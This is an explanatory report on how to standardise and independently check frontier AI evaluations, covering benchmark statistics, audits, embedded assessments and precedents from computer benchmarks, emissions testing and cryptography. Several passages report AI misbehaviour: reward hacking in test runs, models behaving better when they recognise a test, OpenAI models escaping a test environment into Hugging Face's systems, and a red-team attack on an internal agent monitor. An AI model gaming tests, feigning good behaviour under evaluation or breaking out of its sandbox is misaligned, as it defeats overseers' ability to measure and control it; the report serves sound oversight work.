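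Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, the method's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The usual formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

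The method can also reveal problems with the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings had little to do with how hard the questions were for the AI models. On two tasks from another benchmark, the models averaged about 83%, but that figure doesn't show how the results differed. On the task about tables, the models' answers to each question were more consistent from run to run, while results varied more between questions.

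The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty curve, which evaluators can only partly check. No formula can make up for unrepresentative questions. Stanford AIMS Lab also points out that if the harness affects the results, the estimate of a model's "ability" partly describes the harness.

Two defensible statistical methods can suggest different degrees of certainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, reports one difference with a *p*-value of 0.046 in a paired analysis and below 0.001 in a generalized linear mixed model. A smaller *p*-value is stronger evidence of a real difference. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the results.

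### Why 87 does not establish a lead over 83

The Canadian proposals on disclosure gave a range of roughly 74% to 89% for a score of 83 out of 100. This is a 95% confidence interval, which means that if evaluators repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The interval for a second model that scores 87 is about 79% to 92%.

The two intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether the second model is better, because intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. The evaluator needs an interval for the difference itself. If the models answered separate sets of questions, it is

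$$0.04 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times0.17}{100}+\frac{0.87\times0.13}{100}}$$

The square root is the standard error of the difference, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about −6 to +14 percentage points, so the second model could be much better or somewhat worse. If the two percentages stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero only with more than about 610 questions per model.

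Evaluators usually give both models the same questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends comparing the models question by question, which is more precise because it cancels variation that affects both. In the best case for the second model, it correctly answers the 83 questions the first model got right and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four favoured the same model. That is well above the usual limit of one in twenty, so even this case does not establish the ranking.

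The second model answered more of these particular questions correctly. If repeated runs give the same result, its lead in benchmark accuracy is real. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

A confidence interval reflects only the variation included in its calculation. If the scorer wrongly rejects working solutions, adding questions will narrow the interval without correcting that error.

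### What a standard can test and what needs an argument

Much of this evidence can be the subject of a pass-or-fail requirement, but the conclusion an evaluator draws from it usually needs an argument:

| Quality | Pass-or-fail requirement | Duty to give reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Define the ability and compare the results with those of other tests | Why these tasks represent the ability |
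| Internal validity | Have experts re-mark a random sample and report the disagreements | Why the remaining errors do not change the conclusion |
| External validity | List the differences between the test and real use | Why the result should still hold |
| Reproducibility | Repeat the runs and report the results for each task | Why repetition is impossible, if it is |
| Certainty of the score | Give intervals for scores and differences | Why the questions are a fair sample |

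*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results question by question and describes how such data help others check whether a benchmark measures the intended ability or reflects contamination or quirks of format. An evaluator with private questions can number them and publish the result for each without its text.

Statistical certainty is the easiest of the five to put into a clause, which could read: "Before testing, the evaluator shall name its statistical method. The report shall state whether each score refers to the benchmark's own questions or to similar ones, and shall give a 95% confidence interval. The report shall rank two models only if the interval for the difference between their scores excludes zero. A claim that a model is below a threshold, or no more capable than another, shall hold even at the end of the interval least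 favourable to the claim."

The last sentence prevents a developer from benefiting from a small test. Suppose the model that scored 83 is already on the market and the one that scored 87 is its successor. The developer could truthfully report that it found no significant difference, but it couldn't conclude that the new model is no more dangerous, because the new model could be up to 14 points better. Nor would a score of 83 show that a model is below a threshold of 85%, because its interval extends to 89%. To make either claim, the developer would need a larger test or a clearer result.

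Government testers already report uncertainty intervals. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes 95% intervals in its comparison of how well models develop working attacks from known vulnerabilities.

### Is construct validity a matter of judgement?

There is a good case that no standard can settle whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Experts disagree about what words such as "reasoning" and "harmlessness" mean. They also disagree when assessing benchmarks. When two of the reviewers for Bean and colleagues examined the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Desai and colleagues add that weak correlations between safety benchmarks may reflect the complexity of safety rather than bad measurement.

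A numerical pass mark could lead to worse tests. If a standard required a new test to correlate strongly with existing ones, it would favour tests that imitate them and reject a better test that exposed a flaw in all of them. Paskov and colleagues warn more generally that rigid standards could hold back a field whose methods are still changing.

Evidence can show that a test score has been misinterpreted even when experts cannot agree on how to define the concept being tested. DecodingTrust-Fair, which is supposed to measure bias, has a model predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, based on details that include race and gender, and compares the predictions across groups. A model that knows more about real income inequalities may show larger gaps and so get a worse score. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark's rankings were more strongly related to rankings on knowledge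 tests than to those on other bias tests. The score therefore partly reflects knowledge, however fairness is defined.

A standard can therefore require evaluators to consider such explanations: "The report shall name at least one other ability or feature of the test that could explain the score, and give evidence about its effect. If the evidence does not rule out that explanation, the report shall limit the claim to performance on the tasks tested." Under this clause, a developer could report a high GSM8K score as evidence of skill at school maths, but would need more evidence to claim general reasoning ability.

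Decision makers would still have to judge what performance on the tasks means for the danger they are worried about, but the clause would at least stop evaluators from making that judgement in the report without evidence. An evaluator could still choose an implausible alternative that is easy to dismiss, so an independent reviewer should have the power to name another one that the evaluator must address.

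## Checking that the requirements were met

A reader can see whether an evaluator filled in every field of a report, but not whether the entries are true, whether anyone searched for reward hacking, or whether the evaluator left out some runs. To check these things, someone has to examine the evaluation itself, a procedure called conformity assessment.

### From self-declaration to certification

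ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for conformity assessment, divides the process into steps. Suppose a developer claims that its report on 400 runs of a cyber test meets a standard. The assessor first selects the clauses that apply and the runs to examine, then establishes the facts by reading files, interviewing staff and repeating runs. Someone then reviews this evidence and, if it is sufficient, signs a statement of conformity. If the statement is meant to remain valid, the assessor also has to check again later, for instance after the developer updates the model.

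In a self-declaration, the developer itself checks and declares that it met the requirements. This is cheap and quick, and it makes a named company answerable for a false statement. It works well enough for requirements that outsiders can check from the report, such as stating the token budget.

In an outside review, a customer, a government institute or a hired firm examines the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that such reviews of frontier models usually happen under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

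In certification, an independent body checks the report and issues the statement under published rules rather than those private terms. In accreditation, another body, often a national one, checks that the certifier or test laboratory is competent to do particular kinds of work.

### What accreditation would ask of a test laboratory

The obvious model for accrediting evaluators is ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. The standard requires a laboratory to show that its staff are competent and that any method it has developed or modified is fit for purpose. The laboratory must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, watch for threats to its impartiality, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. Its technical records must be detailed enough for someone to repeat the test under conditions as close as possible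 to the original.

The rule on records alone would change a lot, since very few published results come with the settings needed for a rerun.

Even under the rule on impartiality, a laboratory can belong to the manufacturer whose products it tests, so OpenAI's own evaluation team could apply for accreditation. The team would have to show how it resists pressure from the rest of the company.

Other parts of the standard fit AI testing badly. A materials laboratory can validate one method for measuring the strength of steel and use it for years, but an evaluator testing the limit of a model's abilities may have to rebuild the harness for each new model. Each rebuilt harness counts as a modified method that must be validated again. AI testing would probably depend on accreditation bodies granting a "flexible scope", which lets a laboratory change its methods within limits without a fresh assessment.

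Physical measurements also trace to shared references such as the kilogram, but there is no reference model with an agreed level of skill at cyberattacks. As a partial substitute, a laboratory could keep one open-weight model unchanged and test it alongside every new model. If the open-weight model's score shifted, something in the laboratory's setup had probably changed.

Uncertainty is easier to handle for question-and-answer benchmarks than for long agent tests. In long agent tests, an interval that reflects the full uncertainty can be too wide to be useful, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

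Unlike a steel bar, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that a laboratory is testing it. Apollo Research argues that such evaluation awareness is a reason to give outside evaluators deeper access, including "white-box" access to a model's internal workings. A laboratory that could only send prompts might follow every procedure and still measure only how the model behaves when it knows it is being tested.

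There is also a shortage of people to do the work. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the UK's technology ministry, lists skills and access to information among the main problems of the AI assurance market. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialist endorsements. The endorsements make sense because a team that is good at testing cyber skills may know nothing about pathogens.

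### What an assessor has to see

Suppose the invented developer from earlier, whose model solved 12% of 50 cyber tasks, ran the model eight times on each task, 400 runs in all, and reports finding three cases of reward hacking.

The assessor would start with the configuration files, which record the harness version, tools and limits the software actually used. If the report gives a budget of 50 million tokens and the file gives 5 million, the disclosure is false.

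The assessor should next check the run logs, which have to include failed runs, and compare the number of logged runs with an independent record such as the computing bill. A developer that wanted a low score could have made 600 runs and kept only the 400 that scored lowest.

The assessor also needs the model's raw reasoning, because a summary may leave out a sentence showing that the model recognised it was being tested. Developers have a fair reason to guard this material, since rivals could train their own models on it, but an assessor can read it on the developer's premises without taking a copy.

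How many runs should the assessor open? If a share *q* of the runs has a fault, a random sample of *n* from a large test contains at least one faulty run with probability

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If 5% of runs are faulty, an assessor needs to check 59 randomly chosen runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty run, or 299 if only 1% are faulty. The assessor has to draw the sample, because a developer could pick runs without faults.

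Reading records cannot show that the model would do the same again, so the assessor also needs the power to rerun a sample of the tests. The results will differ a little by chance, but if the true success rate were 12%, a random sample of 100 reruns would produce 25 or more successes less than one time in a thousand. An assessor who got 25 successes would have good grounds to demand an explanation, though the cause might be a change to the server rather than dishonesty.

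*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem*, a forum post, suggests that an auditor could run the tests with both the company's own tooling and a standardised set-up, then publish both scores. That would expose weak tooling as well as a false report. The post also concedes that it is hard to verify that the model an auditor receives closely matches the one the company releases.

A clause could read: "The developer shall keep the configuration and the complete record of every run, including failed runs and the model's unsummarised reasoning. The assessor shall choose which runs to examine and shall be able to repeat them on the same model version." The assessor's report needs similar rules. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, recommends that AI auditors in general disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version they examined (CDT, 2025).

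### What assessors see now

Outside evaluators usually send prompts to a version of the model over the internet and see nothing of the developer's internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls for developers to host "embedded assessments", in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of its own staff.

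METR carried out the first of these in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

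Outsiders know of such incidents only because the companies announced them. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting them but points out that nobody outside the laboratories could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests of alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail,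 so it is possible to compare them with what an assessor needs:

| What an assessor needs | What Transluce gets | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | Selected internal tests and safety documents | Whether these include the full settings |
| Run logs | Many transcripts of earlier training and test runs | Who picks the transcripts |
| Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning from a handful of models | Whether other models matter more |
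| Power to rerun | Permission to use some of its own tools and tests | Whether it can repeat OpenAI's runs exactly |
| Further access on request | A decision by OpenAI | How often OpenAI will agree |

If OpenAI refuses a request, Transluce can appeal to the company's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will publish what it asked for and what it received. This arrangement is far better than a connection over the internet, but Transluce states that it is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

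Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the pilot's four assessors seem free to talk to OpenAI employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

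More access would not be enough. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results of these visits useful. The distinction in its title matters for drafting a standard, because an assessor could spend months on site reading what the staff suggest without rerunning a test. A standard should therefore specify what the assessor must establish, and treat access as a means of establishing it.

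### Proposals for audit institutions

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, is the most developed plan for turning such visits into a system. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's safety and security claims and to examine the whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far a reader can rely on an audit:

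- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 adds more non-public information, depends less on the company's word and covers risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at the top level the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither is feasible yet.

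A standard could use these levels to stop a certificate from sounding stronger than it is. An assessor working at AAL-1 might confirm that the report contains all ten fields. Confirming that the developer kept every run and searched them for cheating seems to require at least AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues also want each conclusion to state its conditions and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, so a certificate for a model in one harness would expire after a major change to the harness.

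To keep auditors honest, the paper proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that are obvious candidates for auditing contracts, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical obstacles well, but they also stand to gain from compulsory audits.

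*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from developers and assign an auditor to each audit, so that developers could no longer choose a lenient firm. The memo overstates the present problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors they select, since government institutes also test frontier models. A larger problem is that the fees would be voluntary. If the audits were also voluntary, developers with the most to hide could decline them, so the scheme would need the backing of a law or a purchasing rule. Illinois has already passed a law that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year.

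The developers' own association leaves more to their discretion. In its report on third-party assessments, Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes them as a complement to internal testing, to be used "where appropriate". They can confirm a result, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. Charnock and colleagues quote similar conditions in the companies' safety policies, with Anthropic and Google DeepMind promising outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI "when available and feasible". This is partly reasonable, because an unnecessary audit takes up the time of scarce experts. But in a standard these phrases would turn a "shall" into a "may", because the developer would decide when the condition applies. A drafter could instead specify when outside evaluation is required, for example for any result that a developer uses to justify releasing a frontier model without extra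 safeguards.

A compulsory system can also fail. In CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warn that a badly designed system could miss the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. They cite a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change what employers did. A companion piece, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that experts have reached little agreement on which risks matter most.

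This criticism applies to any standard that certifies only that a procedure was followed. An accredited auditor could truthfully confirm that a developer followed its chosen method, and the public would read the certificate as proof that the model was safe. The auditor therefore needs the authority to reject the method, for instance because the harness does not suit the claim. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to set their own criteria instead of validating the company's.

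### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and, where possible, to that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few third parties appeared repeatedly, and some were funded by developers they helped to evaluate. The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it may have missed other payments.

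Payment can corrupt a result, and small organisations are especially exposed. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small enough to become financially dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar evaluators from accepting any payment that depends on their findings. An evaluator on a fixed fee may still soften a report in the hope of another contract, so the letter also asks for funding that continues after an unflattering result. Transluce avoids the problem in OpenAI's pilot by taking no payment beyond computing, equipment and a workspace, but a nonprofit can do that only as long as its donors agree.

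Another option is a common fund. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes one with a "protected reserve" that would pay for work by a party not involved in the original evaluation. This could help when a company and its assessor disagree, because neither would be paying the second reviewer.

A company can also influence an assessment by controlling who works on it. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, and a standard could allow them while requiring the developer to give a written reason for each rejection, so that it could not quietly remove a tough critic.

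The right to publish is the most contested. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles give a developer time to fix problems before publication and let it request redactions. A delay makes sense when the finding is a working attack. The redaction terms in Transluce's contract are much wider. They cover intellectual property "and other non-public information", and almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It is allowed to say publicly that the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the board's safety committee will receive the full version.

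The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only for a fixed period and only to protect a few interests, such as security and personal privacy. Charnock and colleagues add that the evaluator should tell readers whether a redaction is material to the conclusions. A standard should include both rules, since a finding should not become confidential merely because it is unfavourable.

An assessor also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Von Arx told NPR that interviews with staff show outside researchers what they are missing. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an assessor will probably say less. In its letter, the Forum asks for protection from retaliation for evaluators but not explicitly for employees. A standard could protect employees too, with a clause like this: "The developer shall tell its staff in writing what they may share with the assessor and by which channel,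 and shall not penalise anyone for keeping to those rules."

### Whether companies act on the findings

Even a sound and independent assessment achieves little if the developer ignores it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers had responded to evaluations. Stephen Casper and three co-authors gathered 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety policies.

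Of the study's 211 findings, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response on the public record. The study documents some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved government action that was binding on a company.

Outsiders can confirm a proportionate response to only 25 of the 179 findings, but companies did not necessarily ignore the other 86%. A response counted only if the company published a specific measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the outside finding. A developer that repaired a weakness quietly, or had already found it, would count as having done nothing. Companies sometimes have good reasons for silence, because announcing a repair can reveal the attack. Casper also co-wrote the papers by Brundage and by Charnock,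 which both argue for stronger outside assessment.

A standard can make developers' responses to findings public with little extra work. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and to report on their progress. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* would let a company respond to the final findings by either correcting the problem or giving reasons for disputing them. A clause combining these proposals could read: "Within 90 days of receiving a finding of significant risk, the developer shall publish what it has changed, or why it has changed nothing. The assessor shall test any change and publish the result." The 90-day limit is a guess, and a serious flaw in a model already on the market would need a much shorter one. If the details would help an attacker, the developer could give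 them to the assessor and publish only that a repair exists and whether it passed the assessor's test.

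## What earlier technology standards show

Other industries have had rules on disclosure, validity and independent checking for decades. Computer makers have published detailed accounts of their benchmark set-ups since 1990. Carmakers need an official test result before they can sell a car, makers of encryption products need a certificate before they can sell to most US agencies, and the sponsors of many American clinical trials must by law post their results. Some of these rules changed what companies did, but others mostly produced paperwork.

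Research does little to explain the difference. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Lane (2026) found very little work on whether standards of any kind achieve their goals. Firms that help write a standard may also differ from those that don't, so comparing the two groups can mislead. Case histories can show how a rule failed, but rarely what would have happened without it.

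### Computer benchmarks

In the mid-1980s, computer makers competing to sell systems that process bank transactions backed their claims with TP1, a benchmark that began inside IBM. *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years* (Shanley, 1998) describes two main flaws in TP1. It left out the network and the customers typing at terminals, which inflated the scores, and nobody supervised the tests. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and 24 colleagues published a better test, DebitCredit. It included the network and the users and required vendors to publish the price of the whole system with five years of maintenance. Vendors adopted the name but often dropped the requirements that lowered their scores.

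Eight companies founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) in August 1988 to stop this. Its first standard, TPC-A, came out 15 months later and required vendors to publish all their test data in a "full disclosure report". One surviving report, *TPC Benchmark™ A Full Disclosure*, contains the source code for the tested application and the program that simulated users, the tunable settings of the operating system and database, the price quotations, and a letter of attestation. The equivalent for an AI agent would be the full code and configuration of the harness, far more than frontier developers publish now.

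Disclosure alone did not settle disputes over results. When the first results appeared in July 1990, rivals read the reports and complained, but the TPC had no procedure for deciding who was right. During 1990 and 1991, the council gave that job to its Technical Advisory Board. Any company or member of the public can challenge a result, the board investigates, and the full council votes. If the council finds a significant breach, it removes the result from the official list at once.

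The next dispute exposed a gap in the rules. In April 1993, the consulting firm Standish Group accused Oracle of adding an option to its database solely to raise its TPC-A scores. Oracle replied that it had followed the letter of the specification, which did not mention such "benchmark specials". According to Shanley, Oracle had some justification. Five months later, the TPC banned any technology or pricing that is designed mainly to improve benchmark results and has no use in real applications. The ban took effect in June 1994, and by October Oracle had withdrawn all its results rather than test the option against the ban. The TPC also decided that removing a bad result after publication was too late, because the headlines had already hurt competitors. Since then, a certified auditor has had to approve each result before the vendor publishes it.

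Vendors kept looking for gaps in the rules. IT Jungle (2004) describes how they came up with special low-cost terminals because the pricing rules made them include the cost of a terminal for each simulated user. Other vendors exaggerated their results in advertising. The TPC had adopted fair-use rules against this in 1991, and TPC's *Press Releases* record a reprimand of Oracle for breaking them as late as 2009. Over the life of TPC-A, the top score rose by a factor of 111. Shanley attributes part of that rise to faster products and part to vendors learning how to get higher scores on the benchmark.

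The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a body of hardware and software vendors, instead requires a result with limited tuning. Its CPU benchmarks are real programs that the tester first compiles, or translates into machine code, and a good compiler can greatly raise the score. In the first suite, from 1989, one tool made a single program run at least five times as fast, which raised the overall score. SPEC introduced baseline rules to limit special tuning in the 1992 suite. In the 1995 suite, it made the baseline result compulsory and allowed at most four compiler options in it, a limit it acknowledged was arbitrary. Vendors may add a "peak" result with settings tuned to each program.

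This arrangement could apply to the dispute over whether to test AI models in one common harness or in the strongest harness for each. An evaluator could report both scores, as long as the standard makes the right one compulsory. Chip vendors want high scores, so SPEC requires the lower figure and makes the higher "peak" figure optional. A developer testing for dangerous abilities benefits from a low score, so the standard should require the peak figure instead. The same reversal applies to repeated runs. SPEC allows a tester to run each program just twice if the slower time is the one reported, but a cautious estimate of a dangerous ability would use the better run.

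SPEC's disclosure rules for its 2017 suite require enough detail "to independently reproduce the results", including the configuration file and every setting that differs from the default (SPEC, 2020). SPEC supplies a program that inspects the system under test, so the record depends less on the tester's memory. If a relevant feature is discovered later, the tester has to update the published result.

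Unlike the TPC, SPEC has no independent auditors, and it openly assumes in its rules for the 2026 suite that the tester "is honest". Instead, under those rules, any member can demand the raw files behind a publicly announced result. The files must arrive within 10 working days, and they become public.

Peer review missed a large case. In early 2024, SPEC ruled that an Intel compiler had used advance knowledge of one benchmark program to speed it up. The notice that SPEC (2023) attached to one affected result refers to "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset". Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* reports that the optimisation raised the overall integer score by up to 9%. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared an affected system with a newer, faster one that used a corrected compiler. The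 newer system scored higher on nine of the ten tests and lower on the one that Intel had optimised. SPEC added its notices only after Intel had removed the optimisation, and the results remain in the database.

SPEC's rules at the time stated only that performance methods should help a wider class of programs, and SPEC acknowledged that it was hard to say which methods qualified. Under the 2026 rules, a method counts as a banned "benchmark special" if, for instance, the name of a SPEC program triggers it. A method is allowed if it speeds up at least one independently written, real-world program by more than 1.75%, based on the median of 10 runs with the method on and the median of 10 with it off. If there is evidence for both conclusions or for neither, the committee decides using a list of indicators in the rules.

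A drafter could adapt this for AI: "The evaluator shall report the score with and without any harness feature that has not been shown to help on independently written tasks." The threshold would have to change, because AI scores are much noisier than running times. For a model that solves about half its tasks, reliably detecting a gain of 1.75 percentage points would take almost 13,000 independent attempts with the feature and the same number without it.

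SPEC's system also relies on anyone being able to repeat a test by buying the server and, for $3,000, the new suite. Outsiders can't do this with a closed AI model, which they can't buy and which the company can change or withdraw. SPEC can also publish its programs in full, whereas published AI tasks may end up in training data. Finally, a chip vendor has a strong reason to expose a rival's inflated score. An AI developer has less reason to expose a score that understates a rival model's dangerous capabilities, because a lenient safety test lets both companies avoid stronger safeguards.

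### Vehicle emissions

European carmakers must get each new model approved, which includes a laboratory test of its carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions. In 2009, the EU adopted limits on the average CO₂ emissions of each maker's new cars and used the laboratory results to check compliance. Carmakers therefore had a stronger reason to improve their test results than to improve the cars themselves.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, measure the consequence as

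$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{real-world emissions} - \text{official emissions}}{\text{official emissions}}$$

The gap between official and real-world CO₂ emissions grew from 4% for cars registered in 2001 to about 37% for those registered in 2016. If a maker's official average fell from 160 grams per kilometre to 120 while the gap grew by that much, its official emissions would fall by 25%, but its emissions on the road would fall only from about 166 grams to 164. Agence Europe reports that the EU's auditors concluded that the real-world CO₂ emissions of new vehicles did not drop between 2009 and 2019, although the official figures appeared to comply with the rules.

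Much of this happened without fraud, because the test resembled real driving poorly. Volkswagen, however, cheated on tests for a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company's diesel cars had software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Every car needed an EPA certificate, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, so certification did not catch the software. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits a 2014 analysis by West Virginia University researchers, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, with raising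 questions about on-road emissions. The EPA issued its notice of violation in September 2015.

The scandal sped up reform in Europe. The European Court of Auditors lists a new laboratory procedure (the Worldwide harmonised Light vehicles Test Procedure, or WLTP), an on-road test, compulsory checks on cars already in use, and new powers for the European Commission to test vehicles, withdraw approvals and impose penalties. New cars also carry a meter that records the fuel they burn, which the Commission uses to monitor real-world emissions. In 2019, Agence Europe reported the auditors' warnings that manufacturers might still find ways around the new tests and that many independent organisations could not afford to run them, at an extra cost of at least €80,000 per test.

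The new laboratory test helped narrow the gap for conventional cars. Drivers' own fuel records show that it fell from a peak of 37% to about 8% for cars registered in 2018, then gradually rose to between 11% and 12% for 2021 to 2023. On-board meters show a larger gap, 18% in 2021 and 19% in 2023. Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions* gives the Commission's estimates for 2021 as 23.7% for petrol cars and 18.1% for diesels.

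Official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids are far too low because they assume that owners drive on electricity much more than they do. Díaz and colleagues found that plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official value. For 2024 registrations, the campaign group Transport and Environment puts the figure at six times, 145 grams against an official 24, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. A correction is due in 2027, but carmakers want it cancelled.

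The on-board meter may be the most useful precedent. It showed the gap between laboratory and road results in about eight million cars without anyone choosing a test cycle, and a car's performance in the laboratory does not affect its readings on the road. For AI, the closest equivalent is monitoring a model in real use and comparing its behaviour there with its behaviour in tests. That works for frequent faults, such as shortcuts in coding tasks, but is of little use for rare dangers, such as a model helping someone make a bioweapon.

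The comparison with Volkswagen is also weaker than it looks, because engineers wrote the defeat device and investigators could find it in the software. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it, and no line of code would show this. A law against defeat devices would cover a developer that built one on purpose, but would probably miss the more common case, in which the model learned to recognise tests unintentionally.

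### Cryptography at NIST

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones.

The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve, and a secret number *s* that changes every round. In each round, the generator multiplies *Q* by *s* and outputs most of the digits of the result. It multiplies *P* by *s* to get the next secret number. That is safe only if nobody knows how the two points are related. Suppose someone chose them so that

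$$P = dQ$$

and kept *d*. That person can take one block of output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits and recover *sQ*. Multiplying by *d* gives

$$d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP$$

which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later output. The standard listed the points without showing how anyone had chosen them.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007. They could not show that anyone knew *d*, and NIST left the method in the standard. An appendix explained how users could generate their own points, but a product that needed federal certification had to use the listed ones, which experts distrusted.

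Six years later, *The New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Within days, NIST advised against using the method and reopened the standard for comment. It dropped the method in a draft revision in April 2014 and finalized the revision in June 2015.

NIST's outside advisory committee then asked experts to review how this had happened. In their 2014 report, they advised NIST to hire more cryptographers of its own so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016, NIST adopted a written process that committed it to be open about who contributes to its standards and how it handles comments. Federal law still requires NIST to consult the NSA.

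An open process can also catch honest mistakes. When NIST set out in 2016 to choose encryption methods that would resist quantum computers, it published the candidates and invited attacks. In 2022, researchers using ordinary computers broke two advanced candidates, Rainbow and SIKE. NIST published its first three finished standards in August 2024, almost eight years after the call for proposals, and a faster process might have standardised one of the broken methods.

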